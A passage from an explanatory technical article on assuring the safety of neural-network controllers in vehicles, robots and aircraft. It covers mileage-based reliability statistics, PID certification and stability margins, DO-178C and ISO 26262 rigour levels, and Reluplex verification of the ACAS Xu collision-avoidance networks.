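# Safety assurance of learned controllers in autonomous vehicles and robots

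## Learned controllers and the problem of showing that they are safe

A learned controller is a neural network, or a system built around several of them, whose outputs move a vehicle or robot. Its behaviour comes wholly or partly from training on data or in simulation, whereas a conventional controller follows rules an engineer wrote. Robotaxis, some experimental aircraft and many walking robots now depend on learned controllers. Safety assurance means showing that such a machine is safe enough for a stated use. Developers gather the evidence, and regulators, insurers and customers decide whether to accept it.

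For decades, engineers have assured the safety of control systems in aircraft and cars by specifying precisely what a system should do and then testing it against that specification. A network trained on examples comes with no such specification, and it often has to work on city streets or rough ground, where it can encounter almost anything.

### Feedback control and learned policies

Adaptive cruise control is an everyday example of feedback. The British Standards Institution's vocabulary *Connected and automated mobility* (2023) describes it as a system that attempts to hold a speed and following distance chosen by the driver. Suppose the driver sets 100 km/h and the car slows to 94 on a hill. A sensor measures the speed, the controller subtracts it from the target, and the difference of 6 km/h is the error. The controller opens the throttle, the car speeds up, and the cycle repeats many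 times a second. Engineers call the controlled system, here the car, the plant. The classical way to control it is with a PID controller, which acts on the current error, the error accumulated over time and the error's rate of change.

A neural network can serve as the controller in this loop. It is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. It takes in measurements, such as a camera image and the car's speed, and outputs an action, such as a steering angle. Researchers call a function from observations to actions a policy. A training procedure sets the weights by adjusting them in small steps to improve a score. *Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World* (2026) names imitation learning and reinforcement learning as the two most prominent approaches for networks that drive directly from sensor data.

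Imitation learning scores a network on how closely it matches a demonstrator. Engineers record people driving, feed each recorded image to the network, compare its steering with the driver's, and adjust the weights to reduce the difference. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) traces the method from ALVINN, an early network that mapped road images to steering commands, to PilotNet, which steered a car on real roads after training on human demonstrations. An image of a junction doesn't show whether the car should turn left, turn right or do neither, so later designs also take the navigation command as input.

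Another weakness, which has proved harder to remove, is that a copied policy's small errors compound. Competent drivers stay near the middle of the lane, so recordings of them contain few examples of a car that has strayed. Once the policy drifts a little, the camera records views that were rare in training, the next output is worse, and the car drifts further until it leaves its route or hits something. To address this, ChauffeurNet, a driving network that Guan and colleagues discuss, was also trained on artificially disturbed examples, so that its training data included recoveries as well as good driving.

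Reinforcement learning needs no demonstrator. The policy acts, usually in simulation, and engineers write a reward function that gives points for progress and deducts them for collisions. Training adjusts the policy's weights to favour actions that lead to a higher total. In *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy*, Nebot and Berrio Perez (2026) describe a common approach in which a policy first learns to handle ordinary traffic by imitating human drivers, then uses reinforcement learning to practise rare and dangerous situations, many of them synthetic. They think the second stage could make cars safer than human drivers, but that it is limited by the design of the reward, the fidelity of the simulation and the supply of computing power. Fidelity matters because a policy that brakes well on simulated ice may not do so on real ice.

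### Where networks act in a vehicle or robot

Driving software traditionally splits its work into four jobs: perception, prediction, planning and low-level control. When a car comes up behind a cyclist, perception turns the raw output of cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) into a statement that a cyclist is 20 metres ahead and moving at 5 metres per second. Prediction estimates where the cyclist will be over the next few seconds. Planning picks a path and speed for the car, perhaps slowing down to wait for a gap. Low-level control converts that path and speed into steering, throttle and brake commands. Robot software has the same four jobs, but controls motors and joints instead of wheels.

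A network can do any of these jobs while hand-written code does the others, or it can do all of them together. In end-to-end driving, engineers train the whole chain jointly for the final driving behaviour. Engineers use the term loosely. Guan and colleagues point out that many end-to-end systems keep recognisable internal parts for detecting objects or forecasting traffic, and that some produce a planned path which a separate controller then follows.

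The term "learned controller" covers a network at any of the four places, provided that its output affects motion. This includes a perception network, even though it doesn't control the brakes directly. If it misses a cyclist, the car will drive straight on even when the planner and brakes work perfectly.

Where the learned component sits in the system matters for assurance. An engineer can state the permitted range of a steering command as a pair of numbers, but no one can write a comparable formula for "cyclist". Goodloe's *Assuring Safety-Critical Machine Learning Enabled Systems*, a paper from NASA's Langley Research Center, gives the example of a developer who has many gigabytes of labelled pictures but no specification of a hummingbird.

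### The terms of a safety argument

A developer's safety claim starts by defining the operational design domain, the conditions (roads, speeds, weather, terrain) in which the system is intended to work. A robotaxi designed for dry city streets has left its domain when snow starts to settle. The fallback is what the system does when it can no longer continue as planned. For a driverless car, the fallback should end in a minimal risk condition, which is a stable stop.

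Many of these domains are unstructured environments, meaning places that nobody has arranged to suit the machine, such as a street, a hillside or a kitchen. An adversarial environment contains a person who is trying to make the machine fail, for instance by altering a road sign or feeding false signals to a sensor. Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions a network was trained on and those in which it is used, and it can happen well inside the stated domain. BSI distinguishes an edge case, which is one rare but plausible value, such as a very low sun, from a corner case, which is a rare combination, such as a low sun on a wet road. A developer can test many values one at a time and still miss the combinations, whose number grows much faster than the number of single values. Learned robot policies are well known for coping badly with unfamiliar conditions and for being vulnerable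 to adversarial inputs, according to *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026).

Verification checks a system against its specification. Validation checks whether the system does what people need in the setting where they will use it, including whether the specification was right. A car might stop at every red light, exactly as specified, and still fail validation because the specification didn't account for a police officer waving traffic through.

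Formal verification, the strictest kind of verification, is a mathematical proof that a system, or a model of it, has a stated property for every input in a stated range. Falsification is a search for one input that breaks the property. It is good at finding bugs, but failing to find such an input does not prove that the property holds.

All of this needs a property precise enough to check, which Goodloe calls an actionable specification. "Stay inside this boundary on the map" is one. Another is local robustness, the requirement that small changes to an input leave a network's answer alone. For a network N, a particular input x₀ and a small distance δ, it reads:

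N(x) = N(x₀) for every x with ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ δ

Researchers have put much effort into proving this property, partly because few others are available. It addresses a real weakness, since imperceptible changes to an image can alter a network's output. But the property is narrow, because a network that classifies a stop sign as a billboard, and continues to do so under every small change to the image, still satisfies it.

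A hazard is a condition that could lead to harm, such as hard braking on a motorway for no reason. Under ISO 26262, the main functional-safety standard for road vehicles, carmakers rate hazardous events by how severe the harm would be, how often the situation arises and how well someone could control it. Salako and Muhammad (2026) explain this rating in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*. The standard deals with malfunctions, but a learned controller can also cause harm when every component is working, because the network's training did not prepare it for what was on the road. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It covers the hazards, the measures against them and the test results.

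### Counting failure-free miles

The worst failures are rare, so it is difficult to show that a car is safe by driving it and counting failures, even though this seems to be the most direct evidence.

Let R be the probability of a fatal failure in any one mile. If the miles are independent, the probability of driving n miles without such a failure is (1 − R)ⁿ. A tester who wants confidence C that the true rate is below R must drive far enough that a car with rate R would have only a 1 − C chance of a clean record:

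(1 − R)ⁿ = 1 − C

Taking logarithms gives n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − R). When R is tiny, ln(1 − R) is almost exactly −R, so

n = −ln(1 − C) / R

For 95% confidence, −ln(0.05) is about 3.0. American drivers in 2013 had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so R is 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ and n is about 275 million miles without a death.

That figure made the argument famous in 2016, when Kalra and Paddock calculated in the RAND Corporation study *Driving to Safety* that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about twelve and a half years to cover the distance. (Their version of the formula looks different because they use R for reliability, the chance of getting through a mile safely.) Butler and Finelli had applied the same reasoning to systems such as flight controls in 1993, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They calculated that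 a tester running 10,000 copies at once should expect to wait 114 years to observe one failure in a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission.

The benchmark has changed little since. *Trump’s Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025*, from the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, puts the 2025 rate at 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, which gives 272 million miles. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* estimates a rate of 1.02 for the first half of 2026, which gives 294 million.

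These distances assume a perfect record. With one death, the formula that Kalra and Paddock give for imperfect records raises 275 million miles to about 435 million. They found that estimating a death rate near the human one to within 20% takes 8.8 billion miles. A fleet that was 20% safer than human drivers would need about 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of demonstrating it at 95% confidence. Reported crashes and injuries are more common than deaths, so a fleet can gather statistical evidence about them much sooner. Showing that its rate is no higher than the human one takes 3.9 million failure-free miles for reported injuries and 1.6 million for reported crashes.

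Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that 95% confidence means a clean record this long would occur at most 5% of the time if the true failure rate were above the limit. The figure describes how hard the test was, but it is easily misread as a 95% probability that the car is safe. That probability would depend on what the assessor had reason to believe before the test began.

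A large commercial fleet can now cover the distance. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), a paper on insurance, reports that the American robotaxi company Waymo reached 200 million miles in February 2026. The conclusions that can be drawn from those miles still depend on three assumptions in the formula.

One assumption is that the miles are independent. Cars in a fleet run the same software, so a road layout that causes one car to fail may cause every other car that passes to fail too. A thousand trips down one street are therefore weaker evidence than a thousand trips down different streets. Salako and Muhammad treat independence as an approximation at best, even for repeated decisions by a single piece of safety software under fixed conditions.

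The formula also assumes that the software does not change. The insurance paper's data on Waymo cover 648 crashes between June 2025 and April 2026, and three software versions appear in those eleven months. Under a strict reading of the assumption, the count of miles restarts at zero with each release. Zhao and colleagues argue that the failure rate of the whole car may stay roughly constant as its networks change, if a simple safety mechanism without machine learning catches most dangerous errors. Engineers call such a mechanism runtime assurance when it overrides the controller before a limit is broken. Zhao and colleagues accept this argument only as a first approximation, because a new network makes new kinds of error for the mechanism to catch. Developers also cannot simply extrapolate from a falling rate of bugs. When Butler and Finelli tried this on data from experimental programs,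 finding the last bug that kept one program from its reliability target would have taken about 340,000 years of testing.

The roads must also be representative. Those 648 crashes happened in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin, while the national death rate includes motorcycles, heavy trucks and every kind of road and weather. A clean record in four warm cities offers much less support for a claim about Minneapolis in January than for a claim about those cities.

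Poor records can make the statistics misleading even where the assumptions hold. Salako and Muhammad imagine a safety monitor that makes 50,000 decisions and gets four wrong, twice by intervening needlessly and twice by failing to intervene. Only the failures to intervene leave a dangerous manoeuvre unchecked. If the log gives only the total number of errors, an assessor has to guess how many were of each kind, and they show that guesses meant to be cautious can still lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions.

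Road testing is still useful, and Kalra and Paddock recommended adding simulation, scenario tests and pilot schemes to it. Zhao and colleagues give a method for combining such evidence with road mileage. The assessor states only what the earlier work justifies, for example 80% confidence that the failure rate is below some figure. The method then uses whichever starting belief consistent with that statement leads to the least favourable conclusion. Good evidence from before the road test can reduce the required mileage to a feasible amount, although Zhao and colleagues concede that some reliability targets will stay out of reach.

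A mileage total, a proof or a simulation result therefore means little until one knows which claim it is supposed to support. Three questions apply to any learned controller, whether it drives a taxi or moves a robot's leg. What did its developers claim, and for which conditions? What evidence supported the claim? What did the machine do when conditions fell outside the range its developers expected?

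## How a PID controller is certified

Certification is a regulator's legal recognition that a product meets its requirements. For aircraft, *Formal Methods and DO 178C* (Cofer, 2012) separates approval of the design, called type certification, from the check that each aircraft built matches that design. Engineers have taken PID controllers through this process for decades. Drone researchers still use PID as the default baseline for judging learned controllers, according to *Statistical Turbulence and High-Fidelity Disturbance Fields for Quadrotor Flight Control* (2026). This section follows one PID loop through certification to show where a neural network no longer fits the process.

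### The control law

A PID controller calculates its output u from the error e:

u = Kp e + Ki ∫ e dt + Kd de/dt

Kp, Ki and Kd are fixed numbers called gains. In a car's cruise control, the proportional term opens the throttle in proportion to the present error. Suppose Kp is 2% of throttle per km/h, and a hill requires 8% more throttle than a flat road. With this term alone, the car settles 4 km/h below its target, because the term supplies the extra 8% only while that error lasts.

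The integral term removes that offset by adding up the error over time, so the throttle keeps opening until the error is gone. The derivative term depends on how fast the error is changing. It eases the throttle off as the car nears its target, which reduces overshoot, but it also amplifies noise in the speed measurement.

### Requirements and a model of the aircraft

*Achieving the Best Compromise between Stability Margins and Disturbance Rejection Performance* (Mansur, Lusardi and colleagues, 2009) gives an unusually full account of how US Army engineers used PID loops to control pitch, roll and yaw on a modified Black Hawk helicopter. This was a research programme and the helicopter was not up for certification, but the team worked to formal requirements and measured in flight the quantities it had predicted.

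Certification starts with written requirements that an engineer can test. Older American military rules for attitude hold allowed half a degree of pitch error in smooth air and required a fighter to return to within that limit in 3 seconds after a 5-degree disturbance. The helicopter team used 17 specifications, which covered stability, response to the pilot's stick, resistance to gusts and the workload of the actuators that move the controls. Pilots complained in early flights that a command in one axis made the helicopter drift in the others, so the team wrote a new requirement that the unwanted movement must never exceed 25% of the intended movement and must fall below 10% of it within 5 seconds. In practice, this requirement limits the integral gains.

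The next step is the plant model, a set of equations that predicts how the aircraft will respond. Mansur and colleagues derived theirs from flight data. It had 22 state variables, including the motion of the rotor blades. An optimisation program then adjusted 13 gains until the model met the specifications.

A computer tuned these 13 gains, much as a computer tunes a network's weights. But an engineer can still name each gain's job and point to the requirements that constrain it, which nobody can do for the thousands or millions of weights in a network. The Aerospace Vehicle Systems Institute (AVSI), a research cooperative, studied the problem with experts from Airbus, Boeing, NASA and other organisations. AVSI's *AFE 87* (2020) concludes that datasets take the place of detailed requirements in machine learning, and that a training set is not an adequate substitute because it may be incomplete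 and is not guaranteed to represent the inputs the system will receive.

The loss is smaller when a network replaces a conventional controller. Engineers can still test the whole system against a requirement such as "hold pitch within half a degree", even though they cannot break it down into requirements on the weights. Goodloe therefore recommends concentrating on learned systems that have such a specification.

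### Stability margins

Feedback can make a plant's swings grow if corrections arrive late, because the controller may push hardest when the plant is already returning to its target. Stability margins measure how far a loop is from the point where the swings start to grow.

For example, a drone can hold its heading with a controller that multiplies the heading error by a proportional gain of 2 per second to set the commanded turning rate, so an error of 5 degrees produces a turn of 10 degrees per second. The drone's heading is its turning rate added up over time, so the plant integrates its input. The sensor, computer and motors together add a delay of 0.1 seconds.

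Now imagine a sine wave of frequency ω, in radians per second, travelling once around the loop. The integrator divides the wave's size by ω and makes it a quarter of a cycle late, or 90 degrees. The controller doubles its size, and the delay adds a lag of 0.1ω radians:

size on return = 2/ω

lag on return = 90° + 0.1ω × (180°/π)

A wave that returns around the feedback loop at full size and half a cycle (180 degrees) late keeps itself going, because the controller subtracts the measurement from the target. This subtraction inverts the wave and puts it back in step with the original.

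At ω = 2 the wave returns at full size with a lag of about 101.5 degrees. The phase margin is the further lag needed to reach 180 degrees, which is 78.5 degrees. The lag reaches 180 degrees at ω = 15.7, where the wave returns at 0.127 of its original size. The gain would have to rise by a factor of 7.9 for the wave to return at full size there. This factor is the gain margin, which engineers express in decibels as 20 log₁₀(7.9), or about 18 dB.

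The usual minimums are a phase margin of 45 degrees and a gain margin of 6 dB, which is a factor of two in gain. Mansur and colleagues give these as the standing requirement for flight control, applied at the most critical flight condition. The drone easily meets both. If its designer raised the gain to 10 per second for a quicker response, the margins would drop to about 33 degrees and 4 dB, below both minimums.

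The helicopter team tested this trade-off in flight. They tuned one set of gains to the customary margins and another to margins of 35 degrees and 4 dB. The second set resisted gusts better, but the two pilots who flew both found the customary set more natural and predictable. The second felt twitchy and led them to over-control slightly. The sample is small, but the result suggests that the margins affect handling as well as the risk of instability.

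The drone's loop will stay stable if its real gain is up to 7.9 times the modelled one, or if the delay grows from 0.1 to almost 0.79 seconds, but each figure assumes that everything else matches the model. *An Introduction to Disk Margins* (Seiler, Packard and Gahinet, 2020) gives an example of a loop that has a phase margin of 45 degrees and stays stable if its gain doubles or falls to a fifth, yet can be destabilised by a small change in gain and phase together. According to the paper, engineers designing by hand rarely ran into this problem because their controllers were too simple. When an optimiser tunes a more flexible controller, as in training a neural network, it can improve both margins while making the loop more sensitive to combined errors.

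Margins are also less informative for a network because its response isn't proportional to the error. In a linear loop, doubling the error doubles the response, so the margins are the same for small and large errors. A network's output may change steeply with the error in one situation and hardly at all in another. Engineers can still calculate margins by replacing the network with a straight-line approximation around one operating point. *On the stability analysis of deep neural network representations* (2018) applies this method to several networks that hover a simulated quadcopter, and its margins hold near hover. Among networks with more than one hidden layer (a layer between input and output), the study found no relation between the margins and the network's architecture, so designers have to calculate the margins for each trained network.

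Stronger guarantees are possible for small networks and simple plants. Junnarkar, Arcak and Seiler (2024), in *Stability Margins of Neural Network Controllers*, trained a network with 16 nonlinear units to steady a flexible rod on a simulated cart. Whenever a training step produced weights without a provable margin, a second step moved them to nearby weights that had one. The final guarantee is at least 3 dB and 20 degrees. It covers combined gain and phase errors and applies beyond a single operating point. Their network scored about 2,250, compared with 1,500 for a linear controller with the same guarantee and 3,000 for networks with none. However, the proof used a linear model with a rigid rod, and the guaranteed margins are about half the customary ones. The designer can require larger margins, but this reduces performance somewhat.

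### Gain schedules, simulation and flight tests

One set of gains rarely suits a whole flight. An aeroplane's control surfaces have more effect at high speed, so gains that work on approach may be much too strong in cruise. Engineers therefore use gain scheduling, in which they design a set of gains for each of many combinations of airspeed, altitude and configuration, and the flight computer selects the matching set. Jacklin (2008), in *Closing the Certification Gaps in Adaptive Flight Control Software*, explains that this helps certification because the controller at any fixed flight condition is a classical one that engineers can check with ordinary methods.

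Some uses of learning stay close to this scheme. AVSI describes machine learning as a design aid that finds good gains during development. Engineers then freeze the gains and verify the controller by checking its margins, as they would with gains chosen by hand. *Reinforcement Learning Optimized Flight Control for Interception of High-Altitude Maneuvering Targets* (2026) suggests letting a learned policy adjust the gains in flight, within limits that keep the margins adequate. This would allow a certification procedure similar to today's, but the design suited to it performed worse than another learned design in the same paper.

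A third approach has a learned policy choose from a fixed list of controller gains. In *Forward-Invariant Policy Classes for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Multicopter Control* (2026), the policy chooses among 81 sets of gains and holds each choice for a tenth of a second. Switching rapidly between sets can destabilise an aircraft even when each set is stable by itself, so the method relies on a single mathematical certificate that covers all 81 sets.

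A controller that keeps learning in service is much harder to certify. Jacklin argues that gain and phase margins have no meaning for such a controller because the system is never constant. AVSI recommends that developers freeze a network's weights before certification and recertify every update.

Once the gains are set, engineers vary the conditions in simulation. Testing five values for each of three parameters, such as speed, altitude and weight, takes 125 runs. Ten parameters would take nearly 10 million, so engineers have to sample the combinations or search for the bad ones. RASCLE, a NASA tool that Jacklin describes, searches in the direction where stability falls fastest. A neural network needs at least as many runs, and if it works from camera images, engineers have no short list of parameters to vary.

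The tests become more realistic in stages. Engineers add nonlinear aerodynamics to the simulation, since a loop can pass the linear stability checks and still be unstable. They then connect the real flight computer and sensors, put a test pilot in a moving simulator, and finally fly the aircraft. *AC 25.1329-1C* (2014), the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance on approving autopilots, calls for tests across a representative range of weights, centres of gravity and flight conditions. It calls for severe turbulence and severe windshear to be tested in the simulator, because flying into them on purpose is too dangerous.

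Flight tests can also check the margins themselves. Mansur and colleagues injected test signals into the helicopter's controls and compared the measured response with the model's. The measured gain margin in roll was 7.0 dB, close to the predicted 7.3 dB. In yaw it was only 5.5 dB, which is below the usual minimum and far below the predicted 13.2 dB. The yaw loop would therefore become unstable if its gain rose by a factor of 1.9, rather than the predicted 4.6. The team traced the discrepancy to a motion missing from the model. They could not correct it directly, but they identified the range of frequencies in which the yaw model still agreed with flight.

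Engineers can put a network through the same flights, but they can conclude less from the results about conditions they did not fly. If a PID loop flies as the model predicted at several points, that is good evidence that it will also do so at the points in between, because the same short formula applies throughout. A network's response between two tested points can differ sharply from its response at either.

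### Software levels, tracing and code coverage

The control law is also a computer program, and a coding mistake can ruin a well-designed loop. Developers of civil aircraft software follow DO-178C, guidance from the standards body RTCA. They first assign the software a level based on the worst consequence of a failure. SAE International's *Ensuring the Compliance of Avionics Software with DO-178C* explains that level A is for catastrophic failures, which could kill many people and destroy the aircraft, and level E is for failures with no effect on safety. The level determines how many objectives the developers must meet. Rapita Systems, which publishes a handbook on the subject, lists 71 objectives at level A, 69 at B and 62 at C. At level A, developers must meet 33 of the objectives with independence, which means that someone other than the author does the checking.

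Safety assessors do not calculate a failure rate for the software. They assume, as AVSI notes, that development work of the required rigour has kept out dangerous design errors. This may sound weaker than a measurement, but test hours, like test miles, are too few to prove very low failure rates. Rushby, in *Assurance For Increasingly Autonomous (IA) Safety Critical Systems*, shows what scrutiny of the design adds. Let p be the probability that the software has no faults, and f the probability that faulty software fails in any one hour. The probability of n hours without failure is

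p + (1 − p)(1 − f)ⁿ

The aircraft of one type may fly a billion hours in total, but a test programme can cover only about 100,000. Over the fleet's lifetime, the second term may shrink almost to zero, but the first stays the same. If scrutiny of the design justifies a p of 0.9, the chance of a failure-free life is at least 90%. One aircraft type in ten would still have faulty software, which is too many, so Rushby adds evidence from the fleet's early service. The scrutiny depends on written requirements and a design that people can inspect, which a trained network lacks.

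Under DO-178C, much of this scrutiny consists of tracing each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it, and tracing each piece of code back to a requirement. In a PID program, a reviewer can find the line that adds the integral term and the requirement that called for it. Developers then run the tests and record which parts of the code the tests execute, a measure called structural coverage. Code that no test has reached indicates a missing test, a missing requirement or a function that nobody asked for.

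Level A requires modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC. The tests must use every entry and exit point and produce every outcome of each decision and of each condition within it. They must also show that each condition can change the decision's outcome by itself. Suppose altitude hold engages only if the autopilot is on and the altitude reading is valid. Three tests are enough: one with both conditions true, one with only the first false, and one with only the second false. A decision with ten conditions may need only eleven tests, whereas testing every combination would take 1,024.

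Such coverage reveals little about a network. The program mostly multiplies inputs by weights and adds up the results, layer after layer, so a handful of inputs can execute all of it. A well-trained network and a useless one may run the same code and differ only in their weights, which are data. Some researchers instead measure whether the tests activate every neuron, but Goodloe considers this easy to achieve and not very meaningful.

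The loss of confidence also affects aircraft design. Manufacturers often run the same software on several computers so that the aircraft can survive if one fails. AVSI points out that this protects against hardware faults but relies on the software being correct. Identical copies of a network will make the same mistake when given the same input. AVSI's members concluded that the existing guidance was still necessary for networks but no longer sufficient. Standards bodies have since worked on rules for learned systems.

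### Integrity levels for cars

ISO 26262 applies a similar idea to road vehicles. Carmakers combine ratings of severity, exposure and controllability into an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), which runs from A, the least demanding, to D. Events below A need only ordinary quality management. A sudden loss of braking at motorway speed could reach level D, because it could kill, motorway driving is common and a driver can do little about the failure. If most drivers could cope with it, the level would fall. The required rigour rises with the level, and at D the standard highly recommends MC/DC.

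This works for a cruise-control loop much as it does in aviation. It works less well for a network that detects pedestrians, because a higher integrity level means more thorough checks against a specification, and AVSI notes that pedestrian detection cannot be fully specified.

### What the classical method leaves out

Margins come from a linear model, which assumes that the actuators can deliver whatever the controller commands. Real actuators can move only so far and so fast, and one that reaches its limit is said to be saturated. Mansur and colleagues warn that saturation can lead to oscillations in which the pilot's corrections keep the aircraft swinging, so they included the actuators' limits in their model and wrote a separate requirement for them.

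Saturation also causes integrator windup. Suppose a car climbs a long hill at 94 km/h with the throttle fully open and the target at 100. The integral term keeps adding up the error of 6 km/h even though the throttle can't open any further. After a minute it has accumulated 360 units (km/h times seconds). Once over the top, the car would have to drive 10 km/h too fast for 36 seconds to cancel that total. Engineers prevent this by stopping the accumulation while the throttle is at its limit. The fix is simple, but the gain and phase margins don't show that the controller needs it.

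Models are also less accurate at high frequencies. Seiler and colleagues show measurements from many hard disk drives that match the design model for slow movements but scatter widely for fast ones. A margin of 45 degrees may therefore be ample at low frequencies but too small at high ones. Large movements also make a linear model less accurate, because they take the plant far from the point at which the model holds. In the benchmark used by *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), PID failed every quadrotor task. A more advanced linear controller did well only at keeping a pole balanced on a cart, although it used the benchmark's default settings and might have done better with more tuning.

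Even a loop with none of these faults only follows its target. According to the FAA guidance, an autopilot can go on flying normally while ice builds up on the wings. Its corrections hide the change from the pilots, who may discover that the aircraft is hard to control only when the autopilot disengages. The corrections can also hide a loss of thrust on one side. If a pilot selects a climb rate that the aircraft cannot sustain, the aircraft may lose speed as the autopilot tries to hold that rate. In a self-driving car, a PID loop may keep the wheels within centimetres of the planner's path, and its margins will be the same whether or not a cyclist is on that path.

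## ACAS Xu: proving properties of a neural network

When a network is small, engineers can use formal verification to cover the inputs between tested points. Researchers developed much of this method on an early neural-network prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that advises an unmanned aircraft when to turn to avoid another aircraft.

### From a lookup table to 45 networks

ACAS Xu began as a lookup table. Its designers modelled an encounter between two aircraft as a series of decisions under uncertainty and computed a score for every possible advisory in every situation. According to Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, the table took up hundreds of gigabytes. Removing entries where the scores changed smoothly reduced it to just over 2 GB. This was still too large for the computers already certified for aircraft,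 which the paper estimated would need a table smaller than 120 MB.

Seven quantities define a situation: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), its bearing, its relative heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. The five advisories are "clear of conflict" (no turn needed), a weak left or right turn at 1.5 degrees per second, and a strong left or right turn at 3 degrees per second. Even the thinned table has 120 million situations and 600 million scores.

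Julian and colleagues trained a network to reproduce the scores. A small error in a score can change which advisory ranks best, so they penalised errors more heavily when those errors made the best advisory look worse or another look better. In one comparison, this raised agreement with the table's turn advisories from 72–74% to 90–94%. The network needed only 2.4 MB, and in simulated encounters it performed better than the table on most measures of safety and efficiency.

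To speed up the calculation, the developers later replaced the single network with 45, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time to loss of vertical separation. Each network has five inputs, five outputs and 300 units in six hidden layers (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017, *Reluplex*). Each output is the score of one advisory, and in these networks the lowest score is the best.

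ACAS Xu is an unusually favourable case because the table gives a reference answer at 120 million points, whereas nobody has such a table for pictures of cyclists. But real aircraft also encounter situations that fall between those points, where only the network gives an answer.

### One safety property

Katz and colleagues checked ten properties. Property 3 requires that if an intruder is close, straight ahead and flying towards the drone, the network must not advise "clear of conflict". As a condition on inputs and outputs, it reads:

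if 1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v_own ≥ 980 and v_int ≥ 960,

then score(clear) > the lowest of the four turn scores

Here ρ is the distance in feet, and θ and ψ are the intruder's bearing and relative heading in radians. Speeds are in feet per second. A bearing of 0.06 radians is about 3.4 degrees from straight ahead, and a relative heading of 3.10 means the aircraft are flying in almost opposite directions.

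The conditions describe a five-dimensional box with infinitely many points, so testing cannot cover them all. Instead, a program called a verifier searches the box for a violation, which is a point where the score for "clear" is less than or equal to the score for every turn. If the verifier shows that no such point exists, the property holds everywhere in the box.

### How Reluplex searches for a violation

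Each hidden unit adds up its weighted inputs and applies a function called ReLU, which leaves a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. If we fix which units are on (positive) and which are off (zero), the network is linear, and the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear constraints, can determine whether a violation exists. But 300 units have 2³⁰⁰ combinations of states, or about 10⁹⁰, which is too many to check one by one.

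Reluplex, the solver that Katz and colleagues wrote, avoids most of these combinations by postponing the choice. It treats a unit's input and output as separate variables, lets them disagree for a while, and repairs the disagreements one by one. Their own illustration is a network with one input x, two hidden units and an output y:

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

Suppose the question is whether y can reach 0.5 when x is between 0 and 1. The solver starts with every value at zero. It raises y to 0.5, which forces the first unit's output up to 0.5. That unit's input is still zero, so the solver raises both the input and x to 0.5. The second unit now has an input of −0.5 and an output of zero, which is correct for a negative input. All the values are now consistent, so the solver has found the answer x = 0.5 without fixing any unit's state in advance.

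Now let x lie between −0.4 and 0.4. Each unit's output can be as high as 0.4, so the ranges alone would allow y to reach 0.8. The solver keeps repairing one unit and breaking the other, so it splits the problem into two cases. If the first unit is on, then x is at least zero, so the second unit is off and y equals x, which is at most 0.4. If the first unit is off, y equals −x, which is also at most 0.4. The solver has therefore proved that y stays below 0.5.

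Fixing one unit in this example also fixed the other, and the same thing happened on a larger scale in the ACAS Xu networks. Katz and colleagues split on a unit only after repairing it five times, and they often found that splitting on about 10% of the units settled the rest.

### What Reluplex proved

Some of the ten properties applied to nearly all the networks and others to only one, for a total of 171 checks. Reluplex proved the property in 130, found counterexamples in 36 and ran out of time on five. The completed checks took about ten days of computing. Proving property 3 on all 42 networks tested took just under 8 hours. Property 6 requires one network to advise "clear" when the intruder is far enough away, and proving it took 50 hours and more than half a million splits.

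Of the 36 counterexamples, 35 concerned property 2, which requires that "clear" never be the worst-scoring advisory when the intruder is distant and much slower than the drone. On review, the networks' behaviour was acceptable and the property was too strict, a kind of mistake that validation is meant to catch. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory, so after a turn they may continue to favour turning.

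The remaining counterexample, to property 8, exposed a real fault. This property covers a drone that has just received a "weak left" advisory and will lose vertical separation in 100 seconds, with the intruder behind it and flying in nearly the same direction. The network should either continue with "weak left" or advise "clear". After 11 hours, Reluplex found an input for which the network gave one of the other three advisories, contrary to the lookup table. Simulations had already shown signs of this discrepancy, and Katz and colleagues expected retraining to correct it.

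These proofs could themselves be wrong, because Reluplex used floating-point arithmetic for speed and rounding errors could build up over millions of steps. Katz and colleagues monitored and corrected the errors, but acknowledged that this did not guarantee a correct result.

### From one decision to a whole encounter

Property 3 also shows that correct advice from the network may not prevent a near mid-air collision. It covers situations in which the aircraft are at most 1,800 feet apart and approaching each other at 1,940 feet per second or more, so they meet in less than a second. In that time a strong turn moves the drone about 22 feet sideways. If the aircraft are at the same height, they will pass well within 500 feet of each other, which counts as a near mid-air collision. The outcome depends on the earlier advisories, how the aircraft responded, and whether one advisory undid the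 effect of another. Checking the network together with the aircraft's motion is called closed-loop verification, as opposed to open-loop verification, which checks the network by itself.

In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) tried to prove that the closed loop was safe over its full range of speeds. They assumed perfect sensors, immediate and exact turns, and an intruder flying straight at constant speed. Real encounters are harder, so a system ought to be safe at least under these conditions.

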